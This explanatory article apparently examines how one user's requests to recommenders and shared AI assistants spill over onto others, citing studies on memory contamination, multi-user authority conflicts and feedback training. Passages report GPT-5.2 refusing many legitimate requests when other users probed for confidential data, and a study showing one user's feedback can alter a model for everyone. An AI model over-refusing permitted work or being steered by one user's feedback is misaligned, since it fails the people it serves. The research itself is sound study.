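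4. The matching videos join the ordinary candidates for her feed. The ranking gives them a temporary boost and can reserve a few of the top positions for a newly added interest.
5. A controller tracks how much she has recently seen on each interest, including videos that the ordinary system chose. It promotes an interest less as this exposure rises, and looks for new videos once it fades.

Other creators lose out most obviously in the reserved positions, because a matching video can take a top place even if its score is too low to rank there otherwise.

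The controller doesn't update any model parameters (the learned numbers that determine the model's predictions), so adding an interest doesn't directly change anyone else's feed. But the user's responses to the new videos enter the ordinary learning process, as Guo and colleagues intend. The system brings in painting videos from outside her usual recommendations, and the main model learns from her responses, so it can later supply such videos without help.

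If the main model also ranks videos for other people, its parameters are shared state, meaning that one user's interaction changes them and other users rely on them, like the common memory of an assistant that several people use. A single user's responses would probably make very little difference to anyone else, but millions of users adding the same interest might have a larger effect.

### What Meta measured

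On the day users added new interests, the average user received a matching video for 79.6% of them. Matching videos made up at least 5% of recommendations for 82.6% of eligible users who had added an interest. A separate AI model analyzed a sample of the videos and classified 87.2% of the impressions as on topic.

Some of these videos would have appeared anyway. In a randomized experiment, Guo and colleagues switched off the parts of the system one after another, and same-day delivery fell by a total of 33.5 percentage points. The extra searches accounted for 13.7 points, the reserved positions for 11.1 and the ranking boosts for 8.7, although removing them in a different order could have changed this split. Subtracting 33.5 from 79.6 suggests that a little under half of new interests would have received a matching video without these parts, but this estimate is rough because the two figures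 use slightly different definitions. The 5% figure also includes videos that the ordinary system chose, so it doesn't show how many videos the requests displaced.

The users liked 11.55% of the matching videos and 9.90% of the others, but they skipped more of the matching videos within three seconds and spent 10% less time on each.

Requests to see less of something worked too. One experiment added a rule that ranks videos lower if they resemble a subject the user has rejected. Rejected subjects reappeared 11.8% less often on the same day and 24.0% less often after 28 days than with the existing filter alone. A creator whose videos only resemble the rejected subject might lose views under this rule, but the experiment measured only how often rejected subjects reappeared.

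None of the reported measures shows how the requests affected creators or users who gave no instruction. The delivery figures cover only people who had added or rejected interests. In a separate review, 393 users rated about 88.5% of their displayed interests as accurate. Some of them may never have typed an instruction, but the review tested whether their own profiles were right, not whether other people's requests had changed their feeds. The measure of "flooding", which fell by 15.4% after an improvement to the controller, also concerns only whether an individual user sees too much of one subject.

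The randomized experiments couldn't easily have revealed such losses, because people in both groups would normally see videos from the same creators and may depend on the same model. This interference, in which one person's treatment affects another's outcome, can bias experiments on a platform. Meta could still have counted each creator's views before and after a wave of similar requests.

A creator who loses views this way has a weaker complaint than a woman who misses a health worker's call, because creators aren't entitled to viewers who would rather watch something else. The creator's loss is still a spillover harm under the default-policy baseline, because she would have had more views without the request.

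Meta also offers a feature that lets one user's request spread openly. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) describes how a user of the social network Threads can write a public post beginning "Dear Algo" and say what she temporarily wants to see more or less of. Other people can apply her request to their own feeds by reposting it. They choose the change, but creators can lose views without having any say in it.

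### A request as one term in a score

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, propose a simpler design, in which the request adds one term to the user's own score for each item:

new score = ordinary score + w × (how well the item fits the request)

The ordinary score combines predictions such as how likely the user is to like or comment on an item. The weight w sets how much the request counts relative to those predictions. To estimate the fit with less compute, Carroll and colleagues had a language model judge how well films matched simulated requests, then trained a faster model on 220,000 of these judgements. Each new request then needs only one language model computation, even with billions of items to score.

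They tested the method on films. In a simulation, a language model wrote requests to make one person's recommendations resemble another's. The requests closed about 30% to 45% of the gap that remained after the best use of filters for genre and decade. Then 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films, tried the system for eight minutes with written requests and eight minutes with filters alone. They rated their control over the recommendations at 5.4 out of 7 with requests and 4.4 without. The share of recommended films they had already watched was 5% with requests and 15% without.

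Less familiar films may have gained exposure at the expense of famous ones, but Carroll and colleagues didn't report which films gained or lost. They also didn't test what would happen to other users once the ordinary score had learned from people's new choices. Those choices could change other users' scores, even though the formula keeps the request itself out of those scores.

*SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) also measures success only for the person making the request. The benchmark ranks 100 films for a user before and after she changes a written description of her tastes, and checks whether films on the named subject move up or down. One ranking method, which compares the description with each film using numerical summaries, moved films on a subject up even when the user had asked to see less of it. A system can therefore fail the person making the request as well as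 other people.

### Moving a shared model with a few playlists

Some of the most direct evidence of how much a small group can change a shared model comes from music recommendation. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated fans who want a streaming service to recommend a new song to other listeners. Each fan adds the song to one playlist. The fans type no requests and influence the model only through the data it learns from.

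The researchers used a public version of a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to all its users. They took a million playlists that Spotify users in the United States had made between 2010 and 2017, set aside 20,000 for validation and testing, and trained the model on the rest. The model takes the first few songs of a test playlist and recommends songs to follow.

The new song's position in the playlist mattered a great deal. Small groups did best by placing it right after a rare song, because the training data contains so few examples of what follows a rare song that one more can outweigh the rest. Larger groups did better by placing it just before a popular song, because together they could add enough examples to compete with the many existing ones.

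The measure of success was amplification:

amplification = share of test playlists that receive the song ÷ share of playlists the fans changed

An amplification of 1 means that the song's share of recommendations matches the fans' share of the data. When the fans had about 200 playlists, or 0.02% of the total, placing the song after rare songs gave an average amplification of 22.8, while placing it at random gave zero. The highest amplification was about 25, at which the song got 40 times as many recommendations as an ordinary song that appears equally often in the data. Without inside information, a group with 1% of the playlists could use public stream counts for each song and still get more than 85% of the amplification that full information would give.

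These figures are less dramatic in absolute terms. If 0.025% of playlists produce an amplification of 25, the song reaches about 0.6% of listeners' playlists. A group with 2% of the playlists had a lower amplification, around 10, but its song reached about 20% of listeners' playlists.

### Who lost recommendations

The number of recommendations in the test was fixed, so each one the new song gained was one that another song lost. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner checked which songs lost recommendations when fans controlled 1% of the playlists. Across about 2.2 million other songs, the average change was 0.00. The popular songs that the fans had used as markers didn't lose recommendations on average either. Their average change was +2.68 on about 361 recommendations each, well within the margin of error.

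An average over so many songs can't show much about individual losses. Suppose the new song gained 1,000 recommendations. The average loss across 2.2 million songs would be less than 0.0005, which rounds to zero, even if just 100 songs lost all 1,000. A second, more informative analysis grouped the songs by popularity. Losses appeared at every level of popularity, and no other song changed nearly as much as the promoted one. This makes a heavily concentrated loss unlikely, but a little-known song with only two or three recommendations could still have lost one without noticeably affecting the results.

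The researchers checked recommendations against the songs that people had actually put next in their playlists and found that accuracy fell only slightly. They estimate that even when fans control more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the song's new recommendations replace one the listener would have wanted. The fans' own recommendations were about as accurate as before. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which describes the same experiment, also reports that recommendations were largely preserved for participants and non-participants.

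The experiment therefore shows that a small group can greatly change how a shared model recommends one song, with limited spillover. But it was a simulation with one song and one group, and it stopped before listeners could respond to the new recommendations. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that popular artists could use the same methods to get even more exposure. If many groups of fans competed, the losses might fall mostly on artists with no organized fans.

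Other people's behaviour can also improve someone's recommendations. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) analyses a recommender that sums up everyone's tastes in a limited number of patterns and drops the weakest. If only a few readers like a certain kind of book, the system drops their pattern and shows them bestsellers instead. When enough fans of bestsellers deliberately show interest in one of the niche books, the pattern becomes strong enough to keep. If those fans overdo it, the system treats them as niche readers and their own recommendations get worse.

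Between those limits, the change is a Pareto improvement for readers, because some get better recommendations and none get worse ones. The calculation doesn't include authors, and a bestselling author loses a recommendation whenever a niche author gains it. Fedorova and colleagues also simulated such a campaign with data from the book site Goodreads. The targeted niche readers got much better recommendations, and overall accuracy hardly changed, even though the campaign included 80% of the readers who mainly liked the most popular books. In a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 had tried to influence what other people saw.

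### When more data makes a group worse off

In the examples so far, somebody loses because exposure is limited. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) shows that one group's data can harm another group even when nothing is scarce.

In their example, a navigation app directs drivers to one of two bridges without data showing which is faster. The majority, 95% of drivers, can use only the top bridge. Most of the minority can use only the bottom bridge, but one in twenty of them can use either, so the app has a choice of bridge for only 0.25% of all drivers.

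Like many learning systems, the app follows a rule of optimism, scoring each bridge by its average result so far plus an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as more people cross. If the app serves only the minority, it soon has far more data on the bottom bridge, so it sends drivers who can use either bridge to the top one. If it also serves the majority, it has far more data on the top bridge and sends those drivers to the bottom one. When the top bridge is faster, the minority would have been better off if the majority had never used the app.

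Raghavan and colleagues measure the damage as regret, the total reward that people miss by not always getting the best option. The group externality is the minority's regret when the app serves everyone minus its regret when the app serves the minority alone. When the top bridge is better, the minority's regret stays below a constant if the minority is alone, but grows in proportion to √T, where T is the number of drivers, if the majority is present. When the bottom bridge is better, the two results swap, so the majority's presence helps the minority.

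No algorithm can always come close to whichever is better for the minority, learning alone or learning with the majority. The data from the two cases look so alike that any algorithm that does well in one must do badly in the other.

The proof sets the difference between the two bridges' average rewards at 1/√T, where T is the number of drivers. With a million drivers, one bridge gives an average reward of 0.5 and the other 0.499. About 2,500 drivers have a choice, and if the app sends all of them the wrong way, they lose 0.001 each, or 2.5 in total. With 100 million drivers, the total loss is ten times as large, but each driver with a choice loses only a tenth as much. The theorem therefore describes a very small loss to each person, even though the total grows with the number of drivers.

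Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, object that the example is "somewhat pathological" because the bridges become more alike as the number of drivers grows. If the difference between the bridges stays fixed and the app keeps running, it eventually learns which bridge is better, and the early mistakes become negligible relative to long-run regret. In that setting, the majority's presence can only help the minority. Baek and Farias accept that the minority can still lose early on.

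How much this reply matters depends on how long a system has to learn. Roads change slowly, so a navigation app could get past the early period. A video platform has to keep learning about the new videos it receives every day, so for the newest ones the early period may never end. Raghavan and colleagues also found that the problem nearly vanishes if people's situations vary enough and the system always picks what currently looks best. In that case, ordinary use provides the data that experiments would otherwise collect.

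Baek and Farias identify a different, lasting unfairness. Suppose two groups can both try an uncertain option that turns out to be poor. A member of group A loses 0.1 by trying it, and a member of group B loses 0.3, because B has a better alternative. Experimenting only on A is the way to learn with the smallest total loss. B then benefits from what A's members found out. A does as well as it would have without a shared system, but it gets less than a fair share of the benefits.

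Baek and Farias share the benefits by maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the groups' gains, which gives a very low score to any policy that leaves one group with almost no gain. In a test with data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, this considerably improved results for the worst-off group while barely reducing the total benefit.

### One person's demand, everyone's feed

In February 2023 Twitter's owner, Elon Musk, reportedly had the ranking rule itself changed. According to Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, a tweet by President Joe Biden about the Super Bowl got nearly 29 million views, while one by Musk got about 9.1 million. Musk flew back to the company's offices that night to demand an explanation, and his deputies told engineers they would lose their jobs if they didn't fix the problem. About 80 people worked on it.

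Platformer reports that by the following afternoon, new code multiplied the score of Musk's tweets by 1,000. It also let them bypass the filters that select the best content and the rules that stop one account from flooding a feed. People who didn't follow him saw a dozen or more of his posts and replies in their feeds. After complaints, the company lowered the multiplier but didn't remove it.

Timothy Graham, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, collected data on Musk's tweets through Twitter's public interface. He found that views rose by 737% in the hours when the change reportedly took place, and that daily views nearly tripled (Nickels, 2023, *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach*).

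Musk denied the story. According to *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'* (Mollman, 2023), he wrote that a review of six months of likes and views showed no boost above normal levels. He said a bug had briefly given replies the same prominence as ordinary tweets, blamed the story on a disgruntled employee, and announced legal action against him. The two reporters called this "completely false" and stood by their work.

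Graham's data can't distinguish a deliberate boost from a bug affecting replies, since either could have raised Musk's views. Platformer's account is more specific and rests on interviews and internal documents. Musk compared his views with the previous six months, which doesn't directly address the accusation that his tweets ranked higher than they would have under the ordinary rule. His comparison and the accusation could both be correct if his popularity had been falling, as one of Twitter's engineers had reportedly told him shortly before Musk fired the engineer.

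If Platformer is right, Musk's demand changed the policy for everyone who used the ranked feed, including people who had no interest in him. Other accounts' posts must have moved down, but neither Platformer's report nor the analysis of Graham's data measures how much reach those accounts lost.

The size of that loss would also depend on the baseline. Some engineers had estimated that Musk's tweets were appearing only about half as often as they should have under the existing system. If they were right, correcting the fault would have doubled his reach, and other accounts would have lost those views even without the special treatment. Since his daily views nearly tripled, only about half of the increase would then count as a loss caused by the special treatment.

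## Assistants that several people share

Platformer reported that changing Twitter's ranking for everyone took about 80 people. But when colleagues share an AI assistant, one person's instruction can become a rule for the others without anybody deciding that it should.

Suppose Ravi, Lena and Omar work at a hospital and share an assistant that answers questions about patient records. Ravi asks it to count last year's patients. The assistant uses the calendar year and correctly answers 0. Lena asks the same question but explains that by "last year" she means the past 12 months, and the assistant correctly answers 2. It stores this exchange. Omar then asks for last year's count, meaning the calendar year, but the assistant applies Lena's definition and wrongly answers 2.

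The example, apart from the names, comes from *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which calls the problem unintentional cross-user contamination. Lena did nothing wrong, and her definition was right for her. But every instruction has a scope (the people and situations it is right for), and the assistant kept her definition without its scope.

Nothing in this example is scarce, so the assistant could have given Omar a correct answer without taking anything from Lena. His loss is therefore wasteful, as Asha's was when the spare call went to Chitra.

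### How one user's rule reaches another

Yang and colleagues describe a shared assistant as a cycle of three operations:

1. **Write.** After serving a user, the software adds something from the exchange to the shared state.
2. **Read.** When somebody makes a new request, the software retrieves the parts of the shared state that seem relevant.
3. **Respond.** The language model answers using both the request and the retrieved material.

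In symbols, with S for the shared state:

new S = W(S, user, request, answer, actions)

retrieved material = R(S, later user, later request)

later answer = f(later user, later request, retrieved material)

All three functions take the user's identity as an input, so an assistant could in principle check whether a stored rule belongs to the person asking. Contamination happens when the write step saves a rule without recording whose it was or when it applied.

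The researchers tested two systems. EHRAgent writes code to query hospital databases and stores each question with the background knowledge and code it used. They ran it on two collections of patient records, MIMIC-III and eICU. MURMUR simulates a Slack workspace in which the assistant can see its whole history with every user.

They wrote 34 rules that were reasonable for the user who introduced them and paired each with up to three later tasks from other users. They ran each later task three times with the earlier exchange in the shared state and three times without it. They used only tasks that the assistant got right without the exchange. The contamination rate is the share of runs in which the exchange changed the result.

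| What carries over | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning of a term (semantic) | 59.3% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| A way of processing or presenting results (transformation) | 68.9% | 66.7% | 20.0% |
| A way of doing the task (procedural) | 44.4% | 63.6% | 66.7% |
| All rules | 59.6% | 70.7% | 57.4% |

Lena's definition of "last year" is a semantic rule. Another came from a Slack user who agreed with the assistant that the #general channel was only for official announcements. A later user asked the assistant to post a survey in the channel with the most members, which was #general, but it posted the survey in #random, where it reached half as many people.

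In a transformation example, one user wanted a hospital dashboard to show only "zero" or "nonzero". Another user later asked how many times a patient had visited and got "nonzero" instead of 1. In a procedural example, one user ranked medical procedures by counting each patient once, and the assistant then ranked them the same way for another user who wanted every procedure counted.

Omar would probably not notice his mistake, because 2 is a plausible number of patients. On eICU, 98% of the failures were wrong answers like this, and in the other 2% the assistant gave no answer. On MIMIC-III, 59% of the failures were wrong answers.

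These rates aren't estimates of how often current products fail. The researchers deliberately chose later tasks that were related to the stored rule. EHRAgent's memory also held only five entries, and the agent retrieved four of them each time, so it was almost certain to retrieve the relevant one. In a memory with thousands of entries, any particular rule would be retrieved less often, but there would be many more rules that could cause harm. The tests used GPT-4o, which is now several generations old.

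### Cleaning entries before storage

One remedy is to remove personal rules before they enter the shared state. Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite each exchange to keep the basic task, the facts and the steps of the solution, and to delete personal preferences, formatting requests and local definitions. If the model couldn't separate the personal content from the rest, the system stored nothing from that exchange.

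This cut contamination from 57% to 6% on Slack, from 71% to 33% on eICU, and from 60% to only 41% on MIMIC-III.

Cleaning worked best on Slack because the shared state there is only conversation. Once the sentence about #general is gone, the assistant has nothing left to copy. EHRAgent also stores code, and a rule can remain in the code after the cleaner deletes it from the text. In one case, a user asked how much a patient's respiration had changed and said she needed only the size of the change. The assistant's code subtracted the lowest reading from the highest, when it should have compared the first with the last. The cleaner deleted her remark but not the code. A later user who asked for the change got 26, but the correct answer was −1.

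Cleaning cut contamination by transformation rules from 67% to 7% on the eICU hospital database, but only from 69% to 47% on MIMIC-III, another hospital database. The difference seems to come from how often the assistant copies old code. MIMIC-III has 17 tables, and more than half of the queries combine at least three. This makes it harder to write new code from scratch, so the assistant relies more on what it has stored.

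Procedural rules were the hardest to remove because they shape the whole program rather than a single line. On MIMIC-III, cleaning lowered their rate from 44% to 41%. The test included only three such rules, so the drop is probably just one run out of 27.

Cleaning can also inconvenience Lena. If the system deletes her definition from its only memory, she must explain it again next time.

### Storing the scope with the rule

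The assistant could instead keep Lena's definition but use it only for her, much as Meta's recommendation system keeps a separate record of each user's interests.

Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Remembers What?*, built a memory called MIXUA that gives each stored lesson one of four audiences: one user working with one agent, one user with any agent, one agent with any user, or everyone. (An agent here is a language model plus the software that runs it.) Each lesson also describes the situation it applies to. The software first separates private from reusable material, and lessons from the private material can go only into the owner's memory.

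The test used five simulated users and seven agents, which ran on models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each user had preferences about documents, such as a date format, and stated them only in the first of three rounds.

| Memory | Gain in tasks passed, compared with no memory | Preferences followed later |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each user and agent | 4.3 points | 80% |
| One memory for everyone | 11.5 points | 11% |
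| Four audiences (four versions of MIXUA) | 12.8 to 16.3 points | 80% to 90% |

An organisation could prevent contamination through memory by never sharing memory between users, but these results suggest that it would lose most of the benefit. A common memory helped agents a lot with the tasks, but it didn't help them follow personal preferences. They followed 11% of these, the same share as agents with no memory.

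With MIXUA, one user's preference still appeared in another user's memory in 0.9% to 4.8% of checks. MIXUA also can't save a preference for a group, only for one person or for everybody. If Lena's whole billing team uses "last year" to mean the past 12 months, the system can apply that definition only to Lena or to the entire hospital.

A simpler approach is to store everyone's preferences together and label each with its owner's name. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with four recent models in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*. In one version, agents could retrieve other users' preferences, which were marked with their source and described as non-binding hints. In another, agents shared general procedures but could retrieve only the current user's preferences.

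All four models did better on average when they couldn't see other people's preferences, by 1.3 to 7.6 points in a coding test. In some failed outputs, agents applied another user's preference despite the labels and an explicit instruction not to. So the problem isn't confined to GPT-4o, and it seems safer to keep Lena's definition out of Omar's session than to tell the model to ignore it.

Limiting the scope of a stored entry requires the software to enforce the limit on every route to the data. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes tests of MemClaw, a commercial-style memory service already in production, which records each entry's scope and origin. The tests found a gap in its scope limits when a program requested an entry directly by its identifier. The developers have since fixed the gap.

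### When users openly disagree

Omar never knew about Lena's definition, and an assistant with a better memory could have served them both. But sometimes an assistant can't follow both users' instructions. For example, a chief executive might tell it to announce a halt to a project while an engineer tells it to post an update saying that work continues.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 26 language models handle such conflicts. Each simulated user had an authority level from 1 to 10, and the model received all the requests together, under the rule that higher authority wins when requests conflict. One score measured whether the model accepted the right requests, and another whether it carried them out correctly.

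The best models were good at choosing. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3 out of 100, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored 96.9. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5, but GPT-5.4 scored only 74.4. Conflict made models worse at carrying out requests. GLM-5.3's accuracy fell from 94.2% with compatible requests to 91.2% with conflicting ones, GPT-5.6 Sol's from 94.2% to 86.8%, and Qwen3.5-397B's from 92.4% to 82.0%.

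Some models may also rely on cues other than the stated rule. In one variation, the researchers gave the most authority to the person with the most junior job title and explained that authority came from owning the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, while three other models were unaffected.

The order of the requests could matter too. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested 14 open-weight models and found that when one message contained two conflicting instructions, the models followed the first between 72% and 95% of the time. When the instructions came in separate messages, the models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. These instructions came from sources such as the operator, a single user and saved memory, not from several users. But the chat interfaces in the 26-model study had no separate roles for different people,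 so the researchers had to put everyone's requests into one message. If an office assistant does the same, the person whose request comes first may have an unintended advantage.

Explaining the rule more fully doesn't reliably help. When Yang, Zhu and colleagues added a verified list of who had what authority and a procedure for resolving conflicts, Qwen3-30B improved by 7.3 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 worsened by 5.8. Deleting the lower-authority requests before the model saw them raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 15.3 points. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell by 5.2 points, though that could be noise.

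One user can also make the assistant less useful to another even when their requests don't conflict. In a separate test, the assistant guarded confidential information that only some users were allowed to see. GPT-5.2 fulfilled 60.3% of legitimate requests when everyone was present, but 99.5% when the authorised user was alone with it, probably because other users' attempts to get the information made it refuse too readily. The three other models in this comparison also served authorised users better alone, by 2.6 to 9.2 percentage points.

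However, privacy sometimes improved when other users were present. An unauthorised user obtained protected details from GPT-5.2 in 32% of trials when alone with it, but in none when legitimate users were there too.

### Taking the ranking out of the model's hands

Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, propose a layer of ordinary software around the language model. It works in four steps:

1. It looks up what each user is allowed to see.
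2. It works out whose instructions take precedence and writes a plan for each user.
3. It runs a separate copy of the model for each user, so that one person's messages don't enter another's conversation.
4. It checks every answer before sending it, and blocks or corrects any that break the rules.

With the layer, all four models tested on the same benchmark followed the top-ranked users' instructions more accurately in conflicts. Accuracy rose from 31% to 78% for a GPT model, from 58% to 92% for Gemini, from 85% to 96% for Qwen and from 87% to 97% for DeepSeek. Separating the conversations also seems to reduce the excessive suspicion. The GPT model served 59% of authorised requests for confidential information, up from 26%.

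A program can check whether an answer follows this benchmark's instructions, such as a word limit, and the layer corrects answers using the same kind of checks that the benchmark uses to score them. These corrections account for only part of the improvement. They added between 2 and 8 points when requests didn't conflict. They would probably help less in an office, because a real request to "write a tactful announcement" has no such check.

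The layer also does little for people lower down the ranking. In conflicts, it satisfied only 14% to 18% of instructions, averaged over all users, compared with 8% to 16% without it. Fan and colleagues explain that it often has to reject lower-ranked requests to protect higher-ranked ones. The layer therefore makes the assistant follow a given ranking more dependably, which is good for the engineer only if the ranking is reasonable.

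None of this research shows how to choose that ranking. Yang, Zhu and colleagues warn that the fixed hierarchy is part of their test, not a recommendation. They think authority should come from an explicit policy about matters such as who owns a task, and that users should be able to contest the assistant's decision. The review *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) lists conflicts among users as a problem for future work and cites proposals based on social choice theory, the study of rules for combining people's preferences.

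### Learning from feedback

The separate memories and conversations described above do not change the language model itself. But companies also retrain models on what users tell them, which changes the model that everyone uses. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single user's feedback can alter a model's behaviour for all users.

The difficulty is again one of scope, because a single reply can contain lessons that should apply in different places. Suppose a user asks for an explanation, then points out a factual error in it, says that an analogy with a kitchen would help, and asks for a poem about something else. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, present a method called SLIFT that splits such a reply into three kinds of feedback:

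- **Fix:** something every valid answer to the original request needs, such as the correct fact. The model learns it as default behaviour.
- **Spec:** an improvement that suits some cases but that a valid answer could do without, such as the kitchen analogy. The model should use it only where it fits.
- **Null:** anything that offers no clear lesson for the original request, such as the poem. The model learns nothing from it.

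SLIFT trains two small add-ons to the same language model. The "Generalist" is trained on the Fix feedback and drafts an answer. The "Specialist" is trained on the Spec feedback. It takes the request and the draft, then either leaves the draft alone or suggests a specific change.

For Ministral 3 14B, one of the two models tested, SLIFT classified 52% of the simulated feedback and 44% of the feedback from real conversations as Spec, or conditional advice. On the benchmark with simulated feedback, the full method scored 53.2. The score fell to 51.1 when the researchers trained Fix and Spec feedback together into the default behaviour, and to 51.4 when they discarded the Spec feedback. Turning conditional advice into a general rule was therefore no better than ignoring it.

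The Specialist also needed training examples in which the right decision was to leave the draft alone. Without them, the model's score on a separate test of following instructions fell from 69.7% to 57.6%.

These tests measure the quality of answers to new requests, not whether one user's feedback made another user worse off. The Specialist also decides from the request and the draft, without a record of who is asking. That information may be enough to keep kitchen analogies out of legal documents, but it wouldn't solve Omar's problem. He and Lena typed the same words and meant different things, so SLIFT would have to treat them alike unless something earlier in the conversation showed which of them was asking.

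## Detecting a spillover

Omar could have caught the wrong patient count by repeating his question in a fresh session without Lena's definition. A woman who drops off a call list can't check this way, because she never knew she was on it. Whoever runs the programme has to compare her outcome with what it would have been without the request. The easiest way is to simulate both policies before the new one affects anyone.

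### Running both policies on the same people

The software simulates the current population for some weeks under the default policy, then simulates the same people under the changed policy and compares each group's engaged weeks between the two runs. Yang and colleagues measured contamination in a similar way. Verma and colleagues produced 360 candidate reward functions for each simulated programme in about three hours on a machine with 16 GB of memory. The main delay was a limit on calls to the language model, so the check takes little enough computation to run on every request.

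Using the same random draws in both simulations helps because any difference between them then comes from the request. A woman whose calls don't change has exactly the same weeks of engagement in both. With separate draws, chance alone would make about half of the unaffected women look worse off. Because the definition of harm counts losses and ignores gains, those chance losses would add up to a large apparent harm.

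Verma and colleagues summarize each simulation with a utility feature distribution. For one characteristic, such as education, it gives the expected utility (engaged time) of all the people at each level under a particular policy. In the ten-call example, counting only the weeks gained from calls, the distributions for education are:

| Education | Default policy | Share | Weight of 3 on low income | Share |
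|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.5 | 50% | 3.5 | 100% |
| High | 2.5 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 5.0 | 100% | 3.5 | 100% |

The earth mover's distance measures how far a distribution has moved. If each distribution is a pile of earth spread over the levels of education, the distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by how far it travels. Both piles must have the same total, so the calculation here uses shares rather than counts. Half of the earth has to move one level, from high to low, so the distance is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

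With more than two levels, the distance also depends on how far the benefit moves. If half of it went from women with degrees to women with secondary schooling, one level down, the distance would be 0.5. If that half went instead to women with primary schooling, two levels down, the distance would be 1.

In simulations based on ARMMAN data, the reward functions that the Decision-Language Model chose moved the characteristics not named in the prompt by an average distance of 0.302. If neighbouring levels are one unit apart, this is like moving about 30% of engaged time by one level.

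### What the distance misses

The distance doesn't show which group gained. It would also be 0.5 if the highly educated had gained everything, so a supervisor also needs to see the distributions.

The distance can also be small when the loss is large, because Verma and colleagues count all engaged time, including weeks in which people would have engaged without a call. Suppose everyone in the ten-call example has a 40% chance of engaging without one. This adds 20 engaged weeks to each education group of 50 people. Each group then totals 22.5 weeks under the default. After the request, the low-education group has 23.5 and the highly educated group has 20. The low-education share rises only from 50% to 54%, so the distance is 0.04, even though the highly educated group has lost all 2.5 weeks that the calls gave it.

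Some harmful changes produce a distance of zero. Suppose a badly written reward function takes all ten calls from their current recipients and gives five to people with low incomes and high education, and five to people with high incomes and low education. Each new recipient gains only 0.1 weeks, so the total benefit falls from 5.0 to 1.0. But low-income people still get half of the benefit, as do people with low education, so the distance is zero for both characteristics.

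Verma and colleagues score total utility separately, which would reveal this drop. It wouldn't reveal the same change if the new recipients had gained as much as the old ones. Checking combinations of characteristics would reveal it, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Three characteristics with five levels each make 125 combinations, or an average of about 17 people per combination in a simulation of 2,100.

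A simulation can avoid this problem by comparing the two policies person by person. It can list everyone whose expected engagement fell, add up their losses, and then look for what they have in common. Spillover harm is defined for individuals, so the groups are needed only to describe the result.

Even this list will miss a group if nobody recorded who belongs to it. If women who have gone to their parents' home lose more than others when a call moves, the simulation won't show it, because it treats women with identical records as identical.

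### When the estimated call effects are wrong

The simulation reproduces this week's lists exactly, because the real system would compute them from the same estimates, but it can't determine what each call is really worth.

If calls do nothing for the five highly educated people who lose them in the ten-call example, the reported loss of 2.5 weeks does not exist. The simulation can also understate the loss. If the model estimates that each of them gains 0.21 weeks from a call, just enough to put them on the default list, but the true gain is 0.5, the simulated loss is 1.05 weeks when the real loss is 2.5.

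Verma and colleagues invented their call effects, so ARMMAN can't use their results to identify which women would lose most. Estimating the effects from ARMMAN's recorded calls is also difficult because there are few of them. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation*, Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024) built a simulator from ARMMAN trial data. Each woman's estimate combines her own record with the average for everyone, which counts as much as five observations. If the average rate of engagement after a call is 30%, a woman who has had one such call gets an estimate of 42% if she engaged and 25% if she didn't.

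This is a sensible way to handle scarce data, and it suited the study's purpose of testing statistical methods, but it could hide a spillover. If the true figure for highly educated women were 60%, the estimates for them after one call each would average only 35%. The simulation would leave out most of their advantage and most of what they lose when a request takes their calls away.

The default list also tends to include people whose gains the model has overestimated, because the people with the highest estimates are picked. A simulation that uses those estimates will exaggerate what they lose. Repeating the simulation with several plausible sets of call effects, and checking whether the same people lose each time, can partly correct for this.

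### Keeping the budgets apart

A field trial would measure the losses without relying on the estimates. The trial could randomly divide women into two groups and apply the request to one, but comparing the groups can give a badly wrong result if they share a budget.

Suppose 100 identical women compete for ten calls, and a new rule doubles a woman's score. If a trial applies the rule to a random 50, they get all ten calls and the other 50 get none, so the rule looks effective. If the programme then applies it to everybody, all the scores double and each woman's chance of a call is the same as it was before the rule. The trial result was misleading because of interference, which means that the treatment of one woman affected the outcomes of others.

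*Randomization and The Pernicious Effects of Limited Budgets on Auction Experiments* (Basse, Azari Soufiani and Lambert, 2016) shows the same thing with advertisers. In one example, an advertiser who bids 4 wins an auction against bids of 2 and 1. If the experiment also treats the rival who bid 2, that rival bids 5 and wins. The first advertiser now pays nothing, although her own treatment hasn't changed.

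The error can be much larger than the effect. Suppose four advertisers would each bid 5 under the old rules and 6 under the new ones, and the winner pays her bid. Switching everyone to the new rules raises revenue by 1. If the experiment assigns each advertiser separately to the old or new rules, anyone under the new rules outbids anyone under the old ones, so nearly all the revenue appears to come from the new rules. Basse and colleagues calculate that the estimated effect is too high by about 4.3 on average. Assigning whole auctions to one set of rules or the other removes this error.

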